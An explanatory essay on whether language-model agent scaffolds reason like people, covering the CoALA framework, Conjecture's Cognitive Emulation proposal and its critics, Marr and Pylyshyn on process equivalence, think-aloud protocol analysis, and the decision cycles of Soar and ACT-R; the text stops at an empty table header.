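# Do agent scaffolds built from language models reason in recognisably human ways?

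## What an agent scaffold is and why people compare it with a mind

An agent scaffold, which some engineers call a "harness", is the program around a language model that lets the model work through a task in many steps. On its own, a language model turns text into more text. The scaffold selects the model's input, records what happens, runs the commands in the model's output, and calls the model again until the task ends. Its parts often have names from psychology, such as "memory", "planner" and "reflection", which has encouraged people to compare the whole system with a human mind.

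### The language model inside

A language model is a very large mathematical function that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) write this probability as $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of a token $w_i$ (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens before it. After "I went to the", for example, "market" and "beach" each get some probability. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

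The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper. Post-training turns a base model into a usable assistant. Engineers train it on examples of good replies and usually also apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

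For a reasoning model, engineers take this further. They typically reward correct answers to problems in fields like mathematics and programming, and the model comes to write a long stretch of working before it answers. That working is a chain of thought. Ordinary assistants can write one too if the prompt asks them to go step by step. It can help because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input: once an intermediate result is on the page, later tokens can depend on it. (Whether the text also gives a true account of what produced the answer is a separate dispute.)

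Two practical limits explain most of what a scaffold does. A model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. It is also stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the surrounding program resends the earlier messages with each new one.

A model also cannot open a file or search the web, but it can output a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the function, and pastes the result into the model's next input.

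### One short run

Suppose a user gives an agent a household budget spreadsheet, says the total looks wrong, and asks the agent to fix it. The total is in cell B14 and shows 4,310.

The scaffold first searches its memory, here a file of notes from earlier runs, using the user's message as the query. The closest match is a note that this user tends to add new items directly above the total. The scaffold adds the note to the prompt.

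The planner comes next. In a simple scaffold, it is the same language model, prompted to list the steps. It receives the user's message, the note and a description of the available tools. It returns a few lines of text: read the column with its formulas, add up the items independently, compare the two sums, repair the formula, check the result. Ordinary code stores these lines.

Then the loop begins. On each pass, it receives the latest result, assembles an input from the message, the note, the plan and the record so far, and sends that to the model. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, and the loop passes the call to the right tool. The first call is for cells B2 to B14, and the spreadsheet tool returns twelve amounts and, in B14, the formula `=SUM(B2:B12)`. On the second pass, the model's output includes the observation that the formula stops one row short and a call that sends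 the twelve amounts to a calculator. The calculator returns 4,730, which is 420 more than the displayed total; 420 is the amount in B13. On the third pass, a tool call writes `=SUM(B2:B13)` into B14, and the spreadsheet tool returns a confirmation with the new value. On the fourth pass, the model outputs a message to the user and no tool call, which the loop's code treats as the signal to stop. The scaffold then calls the model once more for a one-line note about the missed row and saves the note to the memory file.

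The complete record of such a run is called its trajectory. Someone reading this one would probably say that the agent remembered the user's habit, made a plan, noticed the error and corrected it. Each verb matches something in the record, but a text search retrieved the habit, and the plan was only part of the text given to later calls, whose output could have departed from it. The model ran six times, each time using only its weights and the text the scaffold had assembled.

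### CoALA

The CoALA framework, from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, is the fullest attempt to describe such systems in psychological terms. Sumers and colleagues at Princeton found agents hard to compare because each new one came with its own vocabulary. They took a common vocabulary from cognitive architectures, which are runnable theories of the fixed memories and processes that underlie all thinking. The classical examples are Soar, which they rely on most, and ACT-R.

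Sumers and colleagues connect language models to cognitive architectures through the production rule, an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match. Early production systems rewrote strings of symbols, and a language model does something similar. Given a prompt $X$, it can add many different continuations, and adding a continuation $Y_i$ resembles applying a rule $X \rightarrow X\,Y_i$ with probability $P(Y_i \mid X)$. On this view, a language model is a very large production system that picks its rules by chance. Cognitive architectures were developed to control production systems, so the same controls may suit language models. They offer this as an analogy and acknowledge that it is weak in one respect, because people can't read a model's billions of weights the way they can read a production rule.

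CoALA divides an agent's information into four memories.

- **Working memory** holds what is active in the current cycle: recent observations, goals, and results of reasoning. It persists across calls, and the scaffold builds each prompt from a part of it. The plan and the tool results in the spreadsheet run belong here, and the context window receives whatever portion the scaffold copies in.
- **Episodic memory** stores experience from earlier cycles, such as past trajectories.
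- **Semantic memory** stores knowledge about the world and about the agent itself. The note on the user's habit would count.
- **Procedural memory** covers how to do things. It includes the agent's code and also the model's weights.

An agent's actions are external or internal. External actions, which CoALA calls "grounding", affect something outside the agent, such as a robot arm, a person in conversation, a website or a spreadsheet. Internal actions work on the agent's memories. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to generate new contents for working memory from what is already there, and learning writes to long-term memory. Learning ranges from saving a note to changing the model's weights or the agent's own code. Sumers and colleagues consider changes to procedural memory much riskier than changes to other memories, because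 they can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

The decision cycle ties these together. In its planning stage the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to propose one or more actions, evaluate them, and select one. In the execution stage the scaffold carries out the selected action, which is either external or a piece of learning. An observation may come back, and the cycle starts again. Many agents skip parts of this, as the framework's own survey of five well-known systems makes plain:

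| Agent | Setting | Long-term memory it can write to | Internal actions | Planning stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Kitchen robot with 551 fixed skills | None | None | Evaluates the skills |
| ReAct | Wikipedia, text games, websites | None | Reasoning | Proposes one action |
| Voyager | Minecraft | Procedural (a library of code) | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |
| Generative Agents | Characters in a sandbox game | Episodic and semantic | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Proposes one action |
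| Tree of Thoughts | Number puzzles, crosswords, creative writing | None | Reasoning | Proposes, evaluates and selects |

The spreadsheet agent is roughly ReAct with a place to keep notes. Each ReAct cycle consists of one reasoning step followed by one external action, with no weighing of alternatives. In 2023, most agents still proposed actions this way.

CoALA contains less psychology than its vocabulary suggests. It is a scheme for describing and designing agents, and it includes no experiment that compares an agent with a person. Its division of memory comes from Soar, which built on psychological theories of the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the categories also fit awkwardly. The weights count as procedural memory, yet they also hold a great many facts, which a psychologist would class as semantic memory. Sumers and colleagues decide whether a Wikipedia database is part of an agent's memory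 or its environment by who controls it, a rule that is sensible for software design but has little to do with how people remember. Under this rule, a live Wikipedia that strangers can edit is environment, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to may count as memory.

They also point to differences from people. People seem to think longer when the extra thinking is worth it, whereas most of the agents they surveyed searched to a depth fixed in advance. They also considered recall that adapts to the situation understudied in agents.

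### The looser industry meaning

Software companies also use the phrase "cognitive architecture", in a much less demanding sense. Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, popularised it among developers. His *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (2024) defines it as "the flow of code/prompts/LLM calls" that takes a user's input and produces an action or a response (LLM stands for large language model). Chase ranks designs from lowest to highest, starting with fixed code, which he hardly counts as a cognitive architecture. Next come a single model call, a chain of calls in a set order, a router in which the model's output determines the next step, and a router inside a loop. The highest is an autonomous agent that can alter its own prompts, tools or code.

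By this standard, a program has a cognitive architecture if one model call writes a search query and a second writes an answer from the results. Readers objected that the term already had a long history in neuroscience and cognitive science, and Chase added a note at the top of the post conceding that the older meaning is more comprehensive. Soar, taken as a theory of human thought, could turn out to be wrong about people, but a flow chart of prompts describes only the program. When product documentation calls such a flow chart a "cognitive architecture", the name is not evidence that the program reasons as people do.

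### Three reasons to want a human-like agent

Engineers borrow ideas from psychology because the ideas are useful. Sumers and colleagues want modular agents that share components, and they show how their categories would guide the design of a shopping assistant, which would have read-only semantic memory for the items on sale and writable episodic memory for each customer's past purchases. They also cite comparisons in which Voyager did better with its library of skills than without it. This sort of evidence shows that a component helps. Engineers don't need the component to resemble the human faculty, and they would gladly use a memory that never forgets, even though human memory does.

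A psychologist who wanted to use the agent as a model of human thought would have to reject that memory. Researchers built many of the classical architectures partly for this purpose, and for them a model has to reproduce people's mistakes, delays and lapses as well as their successes. An agent that fixed every spreadsheet on the first attempt would therefore be a poor model of how an accountant thinks, even though it would be excellent software.

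Safety is the most demanding reason for the comparison. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the London AI safety start-up Conjecture, states it most clearly. Conjecture wanted to build AI that, if it played chess well, would do so for the same reasons as a strong human player. It aimed for what it called "logical" emulation rather than a simulation of neurons. The parts may run on any machinery, as long as their outputs and effects follow what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

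The argument is roughly that developers mostly gain new abilities by enlarging systems whose workings nobody understands, a quality Conjecture calls "Magic". As a result, nobody can predict what the next system will be able to do or notice when it becomes dangerous. If engineers instead built a system from understood parts that follow human steps, and carefully tracked whatever Magic remained, they could predict its abilities and keep them within the human range. Society has long experience with that range, and its laws implicitly assume it. The system's failures would at least be of a familiar kind. As a test, replacing the people in any working arrangement with these systems should not drastically change how the arrangement behaves.

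A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) made the design more specific: small models trained for particular tasks, reasoning steps that users can read and edit, and a human in the loop. It also put "agents on top of LLM" on the risky path that the company wanted to avoid. The best-known safety argument for human-like reasoning was therefore not an argument for ordinary agent scaffolds, even though both designs divide the work among named parts. The page also asserts that large language models use logic "entirely different from how humans think", but offers no experiment to support this.

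### Replies to the proposal

The objection most relevant to scaffolds is that a system made of parts isn't necessarily understandable. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, where Conjecture also posted *Cognitive Emulation*, argued that an arbitrary system of many components doesn't automatically have the hoped-for properties. Somebody has to show that the particular architecture is easier to interpret or correct than the alternative, and printing its plans is not enough to make a system interpretable. This seems right. In the spreadsheet run, for example, the plan is readable, but the reader still doesn't know why the model produced it or whether a later call used it.

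Others doubted that the human mind is so transparent. A chess player rated around 1400 wrote in the same discussion that most good moves come from an opaque intuition, trained by many games and puzzles, with only a shallow search on top. To this player, AlphaZero, a game-playing program built on a neural network, seemed to play in much the same way. If so, a system could be good at chess for human reasons and still be full of Magic. Conjecture had conceded in a footnote that much of human intuition is not understood either. The best answer in the thread came from a commenter with a background in neuroscience, who pointed out that engineers could inspect and edit an emulation's connections, wipe its memory, and run it through the same test thousands of times, which they cannot do with a person. These are real advantages, but they come from the emulation being software, so engineers have most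 of them with any model whose weights they hold, human-like or not.

Humans are fairly safe partly because each thinks at human speed and there is only one of each. Several commenters noted that a thousand copies running a thousand times faster would be a different kind of system, whatever went on inside each copy. In April 2023 *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quoted an interview in which Connor Leahy, then head of Conjecture, accepted a version of this point. Leahy expected that such a system could be made superhumanly intelligent just by changing some variables, and said that the safety case would then fail. The protection therefore depends on a responsible user who follows the protocol. Conjecture more or less agreed, and described its aim as shifting the risk from misaligned AI to misused AI.

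Many readers thought the plan was too slow, or too vague to assess. One guessed that it would take ten to fifteen years, while mainstream systems would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. Conjecture had acknowledged in the proposal that its path was slower. A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, described the proposal as a list of desiderata with the "how" missing. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* asked what the building blocks were and what past work showed that anyone could build powerful systems from them. Conjecture had deliberately withheld the technical details because it worried about other developers racing ahead, so outsiders had little to check. By December 2024 the company was presenting its plans under another name, in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024).

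People would probably find a system easier to anticipate if it really did reason by human steps, and none of these replies refutes that central claim of the proposal. But a diagram with human labels cannot establish that a system does reason this way. Engineers can leave the matter open as long as the software works. Anyone who wants to learn about people from an agent, or to trust it because it is familiar, needs to know whether a part named "memory" or "planner" works like the human faculty or only has the same name.

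## How to test whether a program reasons as people do

A program and a person can match to different degrees. They may give the same answers. They may also make the same mistakes, and the same choices where several answers are acceptable. They may go through the same steps in the same order. In the closest match, they also represent the problem in the same way and use the same basic operations. Answers are the easiest to compare, but a program can give the same answers as a person while using different operations. Psychologists faced this problem with the first programs that could solve puzzles, and most of the tests they developed also apply to agents.

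### What "the same process" means

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which someone has to understand a machine that processes information. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for them in two piles shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together these conditions define addition. The middle level is how the machine does it, using a representation of the numbers and an algorithm that works on them. Registers usually use decimal digits, start from the right, and carry when a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical machinery.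 A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register, with neurons in place of transistors.

These levels constrain each other only loosely, so a difference in hardware doesn't settle whether two systems use the same algorithm. Marr and Tomaso Poggio, for example, devised two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception indicated that the brain does not use the earlier one, and gave the best evidence that it uses roughly the later one. Such experiments can work because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they lack information or are near their limits.

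Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, lists other theorists who distinguished similar levels for cognitive architectures: Allen Newell, who helped create Soar; John Anderson, who created ACT-R; and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Pylyshyn's version is the most useful for comparing a program with a person. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, treats two systems as weakly equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. To be strongly equivalent, they must also run the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

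The requirement about basic operations is needed because "the same steps" means little until somebody decides what counts as one step. Suppose a model of a chess player had "find the winning move" as a single operation. It might match a strong player's moves perfectly, but it would explain nothing, because all the thinking would happen inside that operation. Pylyshyn quotes a warning from Newell and the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon that a description is superficial if the essential problem solving happens inside one of its operators. Many scaffold diagrams can be criticised for the same reason, because a box marked "plan" often stands for one call to a language model, and any planning happens inside that call.

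### Two ways to add

Suppose one program adds three-digit numbers by the school method. It adds the right-hand digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries a 1 if necessary, and moves left. Another program stores the answers for all 1,000 × 1,000 pairs of numbers from 000 to 999 and looks up the one it needs. If neither has a bug, they give the same answer to every problem. This makes them weakly equivalent, and we can't tell them apart by checking their answers, however many we check.

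Response times could. The carrying program's working time is roughly

$$T = a + bn + ck$$

where $n$ is the number of columns, $k$ is the number of carries, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the times for starting up, handling a column and handling a carry. The look-up program takes some fixed time $t$, provided it can go straight to any entry. Now let both be slightly unreliable. The carrying program loses each carry with a probability of 5%, and the look-up program misreads 5% of its entries.

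| Sum | Carries | Time, carrying | Correct, carrying | Time, look-up | Correct, look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 + 416 | 0 | $a + 3b$ | 100% | $t$ | 95% |
| 357 + 426 | 1 | $a + 3b + c$ | 95% | $t$ | 95% |
| 357 + 468 | 2 | $a + 3b + 2c$ | 90% | $t$ | 95% |
| 587 + 636 | 3 | $a + 3b + 3c$ | 86% | $t$ | 95% |

The two programs also make different errors. The correct answer to 357 + 468 is 825. If the carrying program loses one carry, it gives 815 or 725, which is off by exactly 10 or 100. If the look-up program reads the next row of its table, it gives 826. Damage would distinguish the programs even more clearly. Without its carry rule, the carrying program fails on every sum that has a carry and still gets the rest right. If the look-up program loses a random hundredth of its table, it fails on about one sum in a hundred, with or without carries. The programs also learn differently.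 Once the carrying program has the hundred single-digit sums and its rule, it can add numbers it has never been given, while the look-up program needs a new entry for each pair.

Pylyshyn calls a match in how the work grows "complexity equivalence". Only the shape of the relationship matters, so a researcher can compare a child with a chip that runs a million times faster. Complexity equivalence is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. A programmer could also fake it by making the look-up program pause for each carry. Pylyshyn would not accept this as a model of the process, because the extra time has to come from extra work. A delay that the program calculates and adds on does not show how it found the answer.

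Adults seem both to look answers up in memory and to work them out in steps. According to *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), a person who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from long-term memory, with no smaller steps to notice. Multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head leaves intermediate results, such as a carried 3 and the partial product 315, in short-term memory. So whether a person looks something up depends on the size of the step in question.

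Psychologists have reconstructed the procedures people follow from their errors alone. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, will answer 26 to 52 − 38, and will get many other problems wrong in the same way. Pylyshyn describes BUGGY, a model developed by Brown and Burton, which used many detailed rules like this one. Without timings or reports from the children, it accounted for mistakes that had looked random and silly.

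### Puzzles solved out loud

Simon and Newell's first well-known program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic in the 1950s. They did not think this success explained human thought. *Human Problem Solving*, their article on the state of their theory in 1970, compares it to stage magic, where somebody who can predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat still doesn't know how it got there. The program showed that a few simple operations on symbols were enough to do the task. To find out whether people used the same operations, Simon and Newell needed a record of what happened between the question and the answer.

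They got it by asking people to think aloud. The transcript, or protocol, gives a sequence of intermediate thoughts, and protocol analysis turns this into a testable model. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, sets out the method in four stages:

1. Work out from the transcript how this person represents the problem, including the goal and the moves they consider.
2. Translate each remark into a move, which gives a path from one state of knowledge to the next.
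3. Look at all the states in which the person made a given move, find what those states have in common, and write an if-then rule that would produce the move there.
4. Run the rules as a program and compare its path with the person's.

Researchers judged a model by the share of the person's steps its rules covered and by how many rules it needed to cover them. The number of rules matters because a model with a separate rule for each step would only restate the transcript in another notation.

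The best-known case is the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and the solver knows only that D is 5. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Trying them all at five a minute would take about fifty days, yet many people finish within ten minutes. They also fill in the letters in roughly the same order. They start with T, because 5 + 5 ends in 0, then find E (9) and R (7), then A (4) and L (8), then G (1). Most people leave N (6), B (3) and O (2) until the end. Simon and Newell explain this order by the rule of thumb of working next on the column with the fewest unknowns. A program that follows the rule gets as far as G without trial and error, and it needs very little memory because it can write each digit into the puzzle as soon as it finds it.

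The book that Newell and Simon published in 1972, also called *Human Problem Solving*, spends 95 pages on one 20-minute protocol for this puzzle. Ohlsson considers that analysis as thorough an explanation of a single solution as anyone could want. But the theory covered only what happens once the solver has a representation of the problem. Simon and Newell admitted that they could not say how people arrive at one, or what suggests the rule about columns. People also make slips and have to back up, which an analysis of the puzzle alone would not predict.

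The shared order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it comes from the puzzle. Any system that worked on one column at a time and avoided guessing would do something similar, however it worked inside. Chess is a better test because it leaves more freedom. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, then return to the starting position and set off again. A program with plenty of memory can instead keep a list of promising positions and always continue from the best one. MATER, a program that does this, appears to be much more efficient at finding checkmates. According to Simon and Newell, people don't search this way because their short-term memory is too small for the list. A program that shared people's less efficient method would match them in something the game doesn't dictate.

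Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, was a bolder attempt to solve many kinds of problem with a single method. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal, picks out an important difference, looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind, applies it, and repeats. Means-ends analysis was prominent in protocols of people proving theorems, and GPS stayed at the centre of the theory for about a decade. Data from more tasks then showed that GPS was a special case. Ohlsson cites a study by Greeno of the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. People solved it in short runs of correct forward moves, whereas GPS would have built up a stack of subgoals. GPS also needed a new table of differences and operations for each type of task, and nobody could say where a person facing an unfamiliar problem would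 get such a table.

### When thinking aloud is good evidence

All of this depends on the transcripts. Ericsson and Simon use a simple model of memory to set out the conditions under which a researcher can rely on them. In this model, people can report only what has entered short-term memory, which holds whatever they are attending to. Most of the conditions follow from this.

People should speak during the task or immediately afterwards, before the contents of their short-term memory are gone. The experimenter should ask them to say whatever comes to mind. Asking for reasons or explanations makes people produce information they would not otherwise have attended to, which can change how they do the task. Putting an image into words may slow them down a little but should not change the course of their thinking. Questions should be about a particular attempt, because people asked how they generally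 do a task tend to give a theory of how they do it. Their reports will leave out highly practised steps, since practice typically makes a process about ten times faster and removes its intermediate results from short-term memory. Experts may therefore have less to report than beginners.

Leading questions weaken the evidence. If an experimenter asks someone "Did you use X as a subgoal?", the person can easily say yes without remembering anything. But if the person says unprompted, halfway through a task, that they are trying to get X first, the remark is hard to explain unless X was a subgoal. For the same reason, asking an agent after a run whether it made a plan would be a poor test.

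Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed a conflict between what people say during a task and what they do. People sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or related rule on only 48.4% of trials. The gap mostly disappears after a correction for guessing. Somebody who knows the right pile on a fraction $p$ of trials and guesses on the rest will be correct on $p + (1-p)/2$ of all trials. Setting this equal to 0.718 gives $p = 0.436$, which is close to the 48.4% of trials with a correct or related rule. In a replication, Dulany and O'Connell found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

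That is impressive, though the task used a short rule that people had in mind as they acted. Ericsson and Simon do not claim that protocols are complete, and they argue that the well-known cases of people misreporting their reasons come from studies that broke these conditions. The conditions do not simply transfer to a language model's chain of thought, because they rest on a theory of human short-term memory. Models would require a separate account of how their text relates to the rest of their processing.

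### Can a flexible model fit anything?

The main objection to this approach is that a sufficiently flexible model can reproduce any behaviour. Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot determine which of two behaviourally equivalent models is right, even if they represent information in quite different ways. Ohlsson, who had used protocol analysis, later objected on more practical grounds that fitting a program to one person's every move is overfitting, because much of the variation is meaningless. People also solve the same problem by different methods. Given clues about the order of some coloured blocks, some people picture the whole stack, while others eliminate answers one at a time. An agent could therefore match one person closely and another not at all.

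Pylyshyn replies that the same argument would make every science indeterminate. With enough adjustments, somebody could reconcile a flat earth with everything observed so far. Scientists reject such a theory because it needs a new adjustment for each new observation. A model of thinking is better supported when researchers fix its parts in advance and it then predicts other kinds of data. In the adding programs, one assumption about carrying had consequences for response times, the size of errors, learning and the effects of damage. Somebody could patch the look-up program to imitate any one of these results, but would need a separate patch for each.

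Timing evidence needs its own assumption, that the same basic mental step takes about the same time whenever it occurs. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that neither processing times nor verbal reports can decide between computational models unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state, so psychologists have to study the brain at the same time. Pylyshyn accepts that the assumption could be false, and relies on different methods continuing to agree. This seems reasonable, but it means that a match in timing alone should not persuade anyone.

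Language models raise a further difficulty, because their training text includes many descriptions of how people solve problems and where they go wrong. A model might produce human-looking steps by drawing on those descriptions. Pylyshyn suspected something similar in experiments on mental imagery. People take longer to scan between distant points on an imagined picture, but they may only be reproducing the delay they know real scanning would involve. Under Pylyshyn's test, which he calls cognitive penetrability, an operation is not basic if it changes in a rational way with what the person believes or wants. So if one extra line in the prompt removes an agent's human-like errors, those errors probably did not come from a fixed limit like the one on human short-term memory.

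### Evidence that bears on scaffolds

- **Errors and choices**, on problems where a human procedure and its rivals would go wrong in different ways. Overall accuracy says little.
- **Growth in work** as one feature of the problem changes, such as the number of carries. For an agent, the count of tokens or model calls is usually a better measure than seconds, which also depend on the hardware and the network.
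- **Order of steps** in the trajectory, especially where the task allows several sensible orders and people favour an inefficient one.
- **Written reasoning**, as something for a theory to predict and to check against the agent's actions.
- **Learning**, including what carries over to new problems and whether the order of practice matters, as it does for people.
- **Damage and editing.** Researchers can delete an agent's memory, replace its plan or change one line of its reasoning, then run the same task again. They can rarely do anything comparable to a person, so the human side of this comparison will usually be the weaker one.

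## The control loop compared with Soar and ACT-R

Soar and ACT-R, the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, run in loops, as agent scaffolds do. Their designers specified each step precisely enough to program, so when someone claims that an agent chooses or learns as people do, we can compare its loop with an explicit theory.

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that Soar and ACT-R have a lot in common. John Laird, one of Soar's creators, had earlier worked with Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom on the Common Model of Cognition (2017), an abstract theory of the mind that covers the structure the two architectures share. It has five parts: perception, working memory, procedural memory (skills), declarative memory (facts and experiences) and movement. In each cycle, procedural memory supplies one internal action that suits the current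 contents of working memory. That action changes working memory, and the change may start a retrieval, a movement or the next action. In models of people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

The Common Model has no module for planning, language or reflection. These abilities have to emerge from long sequences of these small cycles. A scaffold with a planner module departs from this design, though less so when the planner is just another call to the same language model.

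### One cycle of ACT-R

ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers. Each buffer holds one chunk, a small packet of information with labelled slots. There is usually a buffer for the current goal, one for the fact most recently retrieved from memory, one for intermediate results (the "imaginal" buffer), and others for perception and movement. A cycle then goes as follows:

1. ACT-R compares the conditions of its production rules with the contents of the buffers. The rules can test nothing else.
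2. If several rules match, ACT-R chooses one, mostly by its utility, a number that reflects how well the rule has paid off in the past.
3. The chosen rule fires. It changes a buffer, requests a fact from memory or starts a movement.
4. The modules carry out any requests and put the results in their buffers. How fast a fact arrives depends on its activation.

ACT-R's modules can work in parallel, but only one rule fires at a time and declarative memory handles only one request at a time. This bottleneck is meant to describe people, and it implies that two tasks will delay each other whenever both need a rule at the same moment.

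Noise affects the choice in step 2, so the rule with the highest utility doesn't always win. The probability of choosing rule $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{U_i/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}}$$

where $U_i$ is the rule's utility, the sum runs over all the rules that match, and $s$ sets the amount of noise. When a reward $R$ arrives, ACT-R updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the last reward:

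$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(R - U)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and each reward moves the utility that fraction of the way towards $R$. With a constant reward and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, about half of the original gap between the utility and $R$ is left after three updates. ACT-R also reduces each rule's reward by the time since it selected that rule, so a slow strategy receives a smaller reward than a quick one with the same result.

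*Cognitive LLMs*, by Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, includes a log of this process. Their ACT-R model has to decide which of two stages of a factory line to speed up. It starts with a crude strategy of assuming that assembly is always a good place to save time. Five rules fire in a quarter of a second to choose a strategy, take the crude one, decide, check the staffing cost and stop. The check gives a poor result, so the model receives a reward of −2. The rule that took the crude strategy had a utility of 3.0 and was selected 0.2 seconds earlier, so its reward is −2 − 0.2 = −2.2. Its new utility is 3.0 + 0.2 × (−2.2 − 3.0) = 1.96. If a competing rule had a utility of 3.0 and $s$ were 1, the competitor would now be chosen about two times in three. Later in the log, the model tries its expert strategy and receives a reward of 6, which raises that rule's utility from 0 to 0.94.

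ACT-R can also form new rules. When two rules fire in sequence, a process called production compilation merges them into one that skips the intermediate step, including any retrieval from memory. The merged rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R usually still uses the original pair. The merged rule's utility rises each time ACT-R forms it again, and with enough practice ACT-R uses it instead of the pair.

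### One cycle of Soar

Soar has no fixed limit on working memory, and it splits each decision into smaller pieces. It chooses between operators, which are actions such as moving forward, adding two numbers or searching memory. Separate rules propose an operator, evaluate it and apply it, so an agent can know that a move is possible without knowing whether it is any good. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes five phases:

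1. **Input.** New perceptions and retrieved memories enter working memory.
2. **Elaboration.** All the rules that match fire in parallel. Some add inferences, such as that a block is close enough to grasp. Others propose operators or state preferences between them. This continues until no more rules fire.
3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose one operator.
4. **Application.** Rules for the chosen operator change working memory or create a command.
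5. **Output.** Soar sends any commands to the motor system and other modules.

A preference can make an operator available, reject it, rank it above or below another, mark two as equal, or mark one as the best or worst. Soar also has numeric preferences, which estimate future reward and which it adjusts by reinforcement learning, much as ACT-R adjusts utilities. These affect the choice only if the other preferences do not determine it.

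When Soar's knowledge does not settle what to do next, an impasse arises. There are four types:

- **State no-change:** no rule proposes an operator.
- **Tie:** rules propose several operators, and the preferences do not single one out.
- **Conflict:** the preferences contradict each other.
- **Operator no-change:** the same operator stays selected, usually because the agent has no rule for carrying it out.

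Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace that contains the reason for the impasse and a link to the original state. The same decision cycle now runs inside the substate. The substate can use everything in the original state, search memory and imagine the results of actions, but it has its own preferences and cannot send motor commands directly. A second impasse inside the substate creates another below it. Soar deletes the substate once the original decision can go ahead, either because processing in the substate resolved the impasse or because the world changed. In Laird's example, an agent is deciding which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one, which ends the impasse.

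If the substate produces a result, Soar learns from it by chunking. (A "chunk" in Soar is a learned rule, not a packet of information.) Soar traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects the facts they depended on from the original state. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. When the same conditions hold again, the new rule fires during elaboration, and the impasse does not arise. Soar does not learn in this way from decisions based on numeric preferences, because these involve chance, so the same conditions might lead to a different result next time.

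People often describe language models using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic System 1 and slow, deliberate System 2, with a plain answer as System 1 and a chain of thought as System 2. Laird considers applying the distinction to Soar by placing substates in System 2 and everything else in System 1, but finds this too simple. Kahneman's examples of System 1 include adding two numbers and reading a billboard, which in Soar take several decisions and several retrievals from memory.

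### A tie between two doors

Suppose a robot is in a hall and has to reach an office. One door leads to the library and another to the kitchen. Both rooms open onto the office, so the two moves are equally good, but the robot has no rule that compares them.

In Soar, rules propose both moves and no preference separates them, so a tie impasse arises. In the substate, the robot simulates entering the library and then the kitchen, and finds that the office is one move away from each. The substate then returns a preference that marks the two moves as equal, so Soar can pick one at random. Chunking stores a new rule that treats two proposed moves as equal if they lead to rooms that both open onto the goal. If the reasoning in the substate didn't depend on which rooms these were, the rule will also apply in another building. If the kitchen had been a dead end, the same process would have produced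 a rule that prefers the library.

When a reason-then-act agent like ReAct is given the same task, its scaffold sends the model the goal, a description of the hall and the two available actions. The model might write that both rooms lead to the office and that it will go through the library, followed by a tool call, which the scaffold carries out. A reasoning model might first compare the routes at length, which would partly do what Soar's substate does. But the loop has no test for a tie. If the model gives each door a probability of 50%, the program samples one of them, exactly as it would if the probabilities were 99% and 1%.

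The run doesn't change the model's weights, so a scaffold with no long-term memory starts the next run from the same probabilities. If the scaffold keeps notes, it might save the sentence "The library and the kitchen both lead to the office." This could help, but only if a later search finds the note and the model uses it, whereas Soar's new rule fires whenever its conditions hold.

ACT-R would instead have a rule for each door, and if their utilities were equal, noise would determine the choice. Suppose both utilities are 3.0, the robot goes through the library, and the reward is 5 after the deduction for time. The library rule's utility then rises to 3.4. With $s$ at 1, ACT-R has a 57% chance of choosing the library on the next visit, so a random first choice has produced a slight habit.

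| System | At the tie | What it has learned | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
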